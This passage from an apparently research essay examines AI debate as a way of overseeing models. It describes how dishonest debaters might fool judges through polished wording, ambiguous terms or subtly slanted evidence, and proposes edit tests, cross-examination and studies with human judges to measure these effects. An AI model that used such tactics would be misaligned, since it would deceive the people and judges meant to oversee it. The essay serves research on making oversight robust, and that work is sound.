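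| Wordings A can compare | Average gain for A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |

In a test that compared pairs of random wordings, the rate of changed verdicts would be only 0.5 points above the repeat baseline, so most testers would call this judge robust.

Irving describes a similar problem with assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions. He asks which questions the share refers to. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet, and the judge could get most of these wrong. The same reasoning applies to wordings. If one wording in a thousand misleads the judge, a random test will probably miss it, but a trained debater might use it every time.

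As a remedy, Irving proposes letting B overrule the judge on a limited share of questions, so that A can win only with an argument that holds up despite that many errors. Someone has to estimate that share, and when a reader asked how to do this without knowing the true answers, a reply under the post suggested paying for better answers, for instance from larger teams of experts with more time.

Edit tests can help here because they don't require the true answers. If a judge's usual answers to two equivalent wordings of a factual question differ, one of them must be wrong. A judge whose usual answers differ on 6% of pairs is therefore wrong on at least 3% of the texts. The true share could be much higher, since a judge can also be wrong about both wordings.

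During training, a debater can also learn to polish its wording instead of learning to be honest. Suppose a debate has three levels and a ρ of 4, and a dishonest A reaches a false final subclaim only 1 time in 64, the lowest rate that Li and colleagues' proof allows. Suppose also that the judge misjudges 2% of final subclaims when the wording is plain, but accepts every true one and half of the false ones when the wording is polished.

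| A's strategy | Loses with plain wording | Loses with polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0% | 0% |
| Dishonest | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Honesty helps A in both columns, but polish helps more, and A loses less often when it is dishonest and polished than when it is honest and plain. Once A has learned to polish its arguments, honesty also helps only about half as much as before. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. In Kenton and colleagues' early training runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

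To measure this risk, a tester can have a model search for the wording that wins most often, using only wordings that have passed the checks for equal force. The tester should then retest that wording with new readings, since it may have ranked first partly by luck. The search should cover both true and false claims, because a wording that helps both equally does less harm than one that mainly helps false claims.

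Wording can have other effects even when the verdict stays correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a theoretical analysis that a debater can bias each step of an argument by too little to lose the debate, yet reveal a lot about a separate question over many steps. In the paper's example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. An unchanged verdict therefore does not show that a wording was harmless. In the solvent case, a tester could also ask the judge whether the company had been careless, and see whether that answer changes.

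### Opponents who can object to the wording

In a debate, B can reduce the effect of A's wording. Suppose A writes that incomplete records "show" that exposed workers fell ill more often. A judge who thinks A reserves "show" for complete records would raise their credence from 0.75 to 0.82. If B replies that the records have gaps and only suggest a link, the judge should return to 0.75, or go lower if A now seems less reliable. Chen and colleagues found that AI judges responded to only 21% of removed hedges, but those judges had no opponent to point out that the hedges were missing.

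Testing A's speech alone could therefore exaggerate the danger. It could also miss a new danger, because B might object to accurate wording and make an honest A look careless. A tester can study both dangers by varying whether A writes "suggest" or "show", whether the records justify that word, and whether B may comment on the wording. B needs access to the records and a speaking turn after A's claim. B should also write several new replies to each version, because the replies will differ by chance.

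Ambiguity is harder to answer than a missing hedge. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions, describes 2020 work in which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that debaters could win with ambiguous language. For example, A might say that "exposed" workers fell ill more often, meaning those who handled the solvent. When B points out that few people handled it, A says that the word covers everyone who entered the building, and each statement sounds reasonable on its own.

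Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to prevent this. B can question a copy of A from earlier in the debate, which has no access to anything either side has said since. If B asks the copy what "exposed" means, it has to answer without information about which meaning will be useful later. With a language model, this only requires deleting the later messages from its input.

Cross-examination establishes what a debater means, but it doesn't stop a judge from preferring the smoother of two clear sentences. It is also hard to test with human debaters, because they can't forget what was just said in the debate. A tester could approximate it by having debaters define their main terms in writing before the debate, or by questioning a teammate who has seen only the opening speeches.

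### What researchers have measured with human judges

Most experiments with human debate judges have tested whether debate helps people reach the right answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

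| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy for the mainstream judges, but the difference was not statistically significant for the sceptical ones. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. They differed in how they responded to the single adviser in consultancy, who made the mainstream judges less accurate.

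Prior beliefs also affect how a tester should interpret the results of an edit test. Judges with strong opinions start far from the threshold, so a group of them may have a high invariance rate just because they had already made up their minds. Testers should report results separately for judges who start near the threshold.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who had reason to think an AI system was usually right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with a model's help. The model alone got 75% right. People who talked to it got 69%, and those who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, people read a model's answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. The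 researchers did not test debates with several turns, but their results suggest that testers should record what judges believe about the debaters as well as about the question.

Neither study compared different wordings of the same debate. The project page *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes experiments that come closer, which move the same "advantage" from one side of a debate to the other to test whether the winner changes. A change of winner will be evidence of bias only if the advantage is something a rational judge should ignore, such as a smoother style. The project aimed to finish a first version by September 2026.

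UK AISI asks for experiments on how small changes affect oversight methods with human judges. It says these methods depend on small changes to the input not drastically changing the output, which researchers may be unable to prove. It also asks researchers to try prover-estimator debate with human participants and to test whether cross-examination helps in human experiments.

UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on the first request, so no known study has applied validated edits to debates and measured the effect on human judges. The available evidence comes from AI judges, and from people who read single statements, short problems or mock trials. It suggests effects to look for, but not how large they would be after an opponent has replied.

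A first study could use about a hundred debates on factual questions with known answers. Each judge would read one of three versions of a debate: the original, a random rewording of equal force, or the rewording that a model had found most likely to win. In half the debates, the opponent could respond to the wording. Some judges would read the same version again weeks later, to provide the repeat baseline. The researchers should also give other judges only the narrow questions from the end of each debate, in the same wordings, because the shifts in those answers are the ones to multiply by K or ρ.
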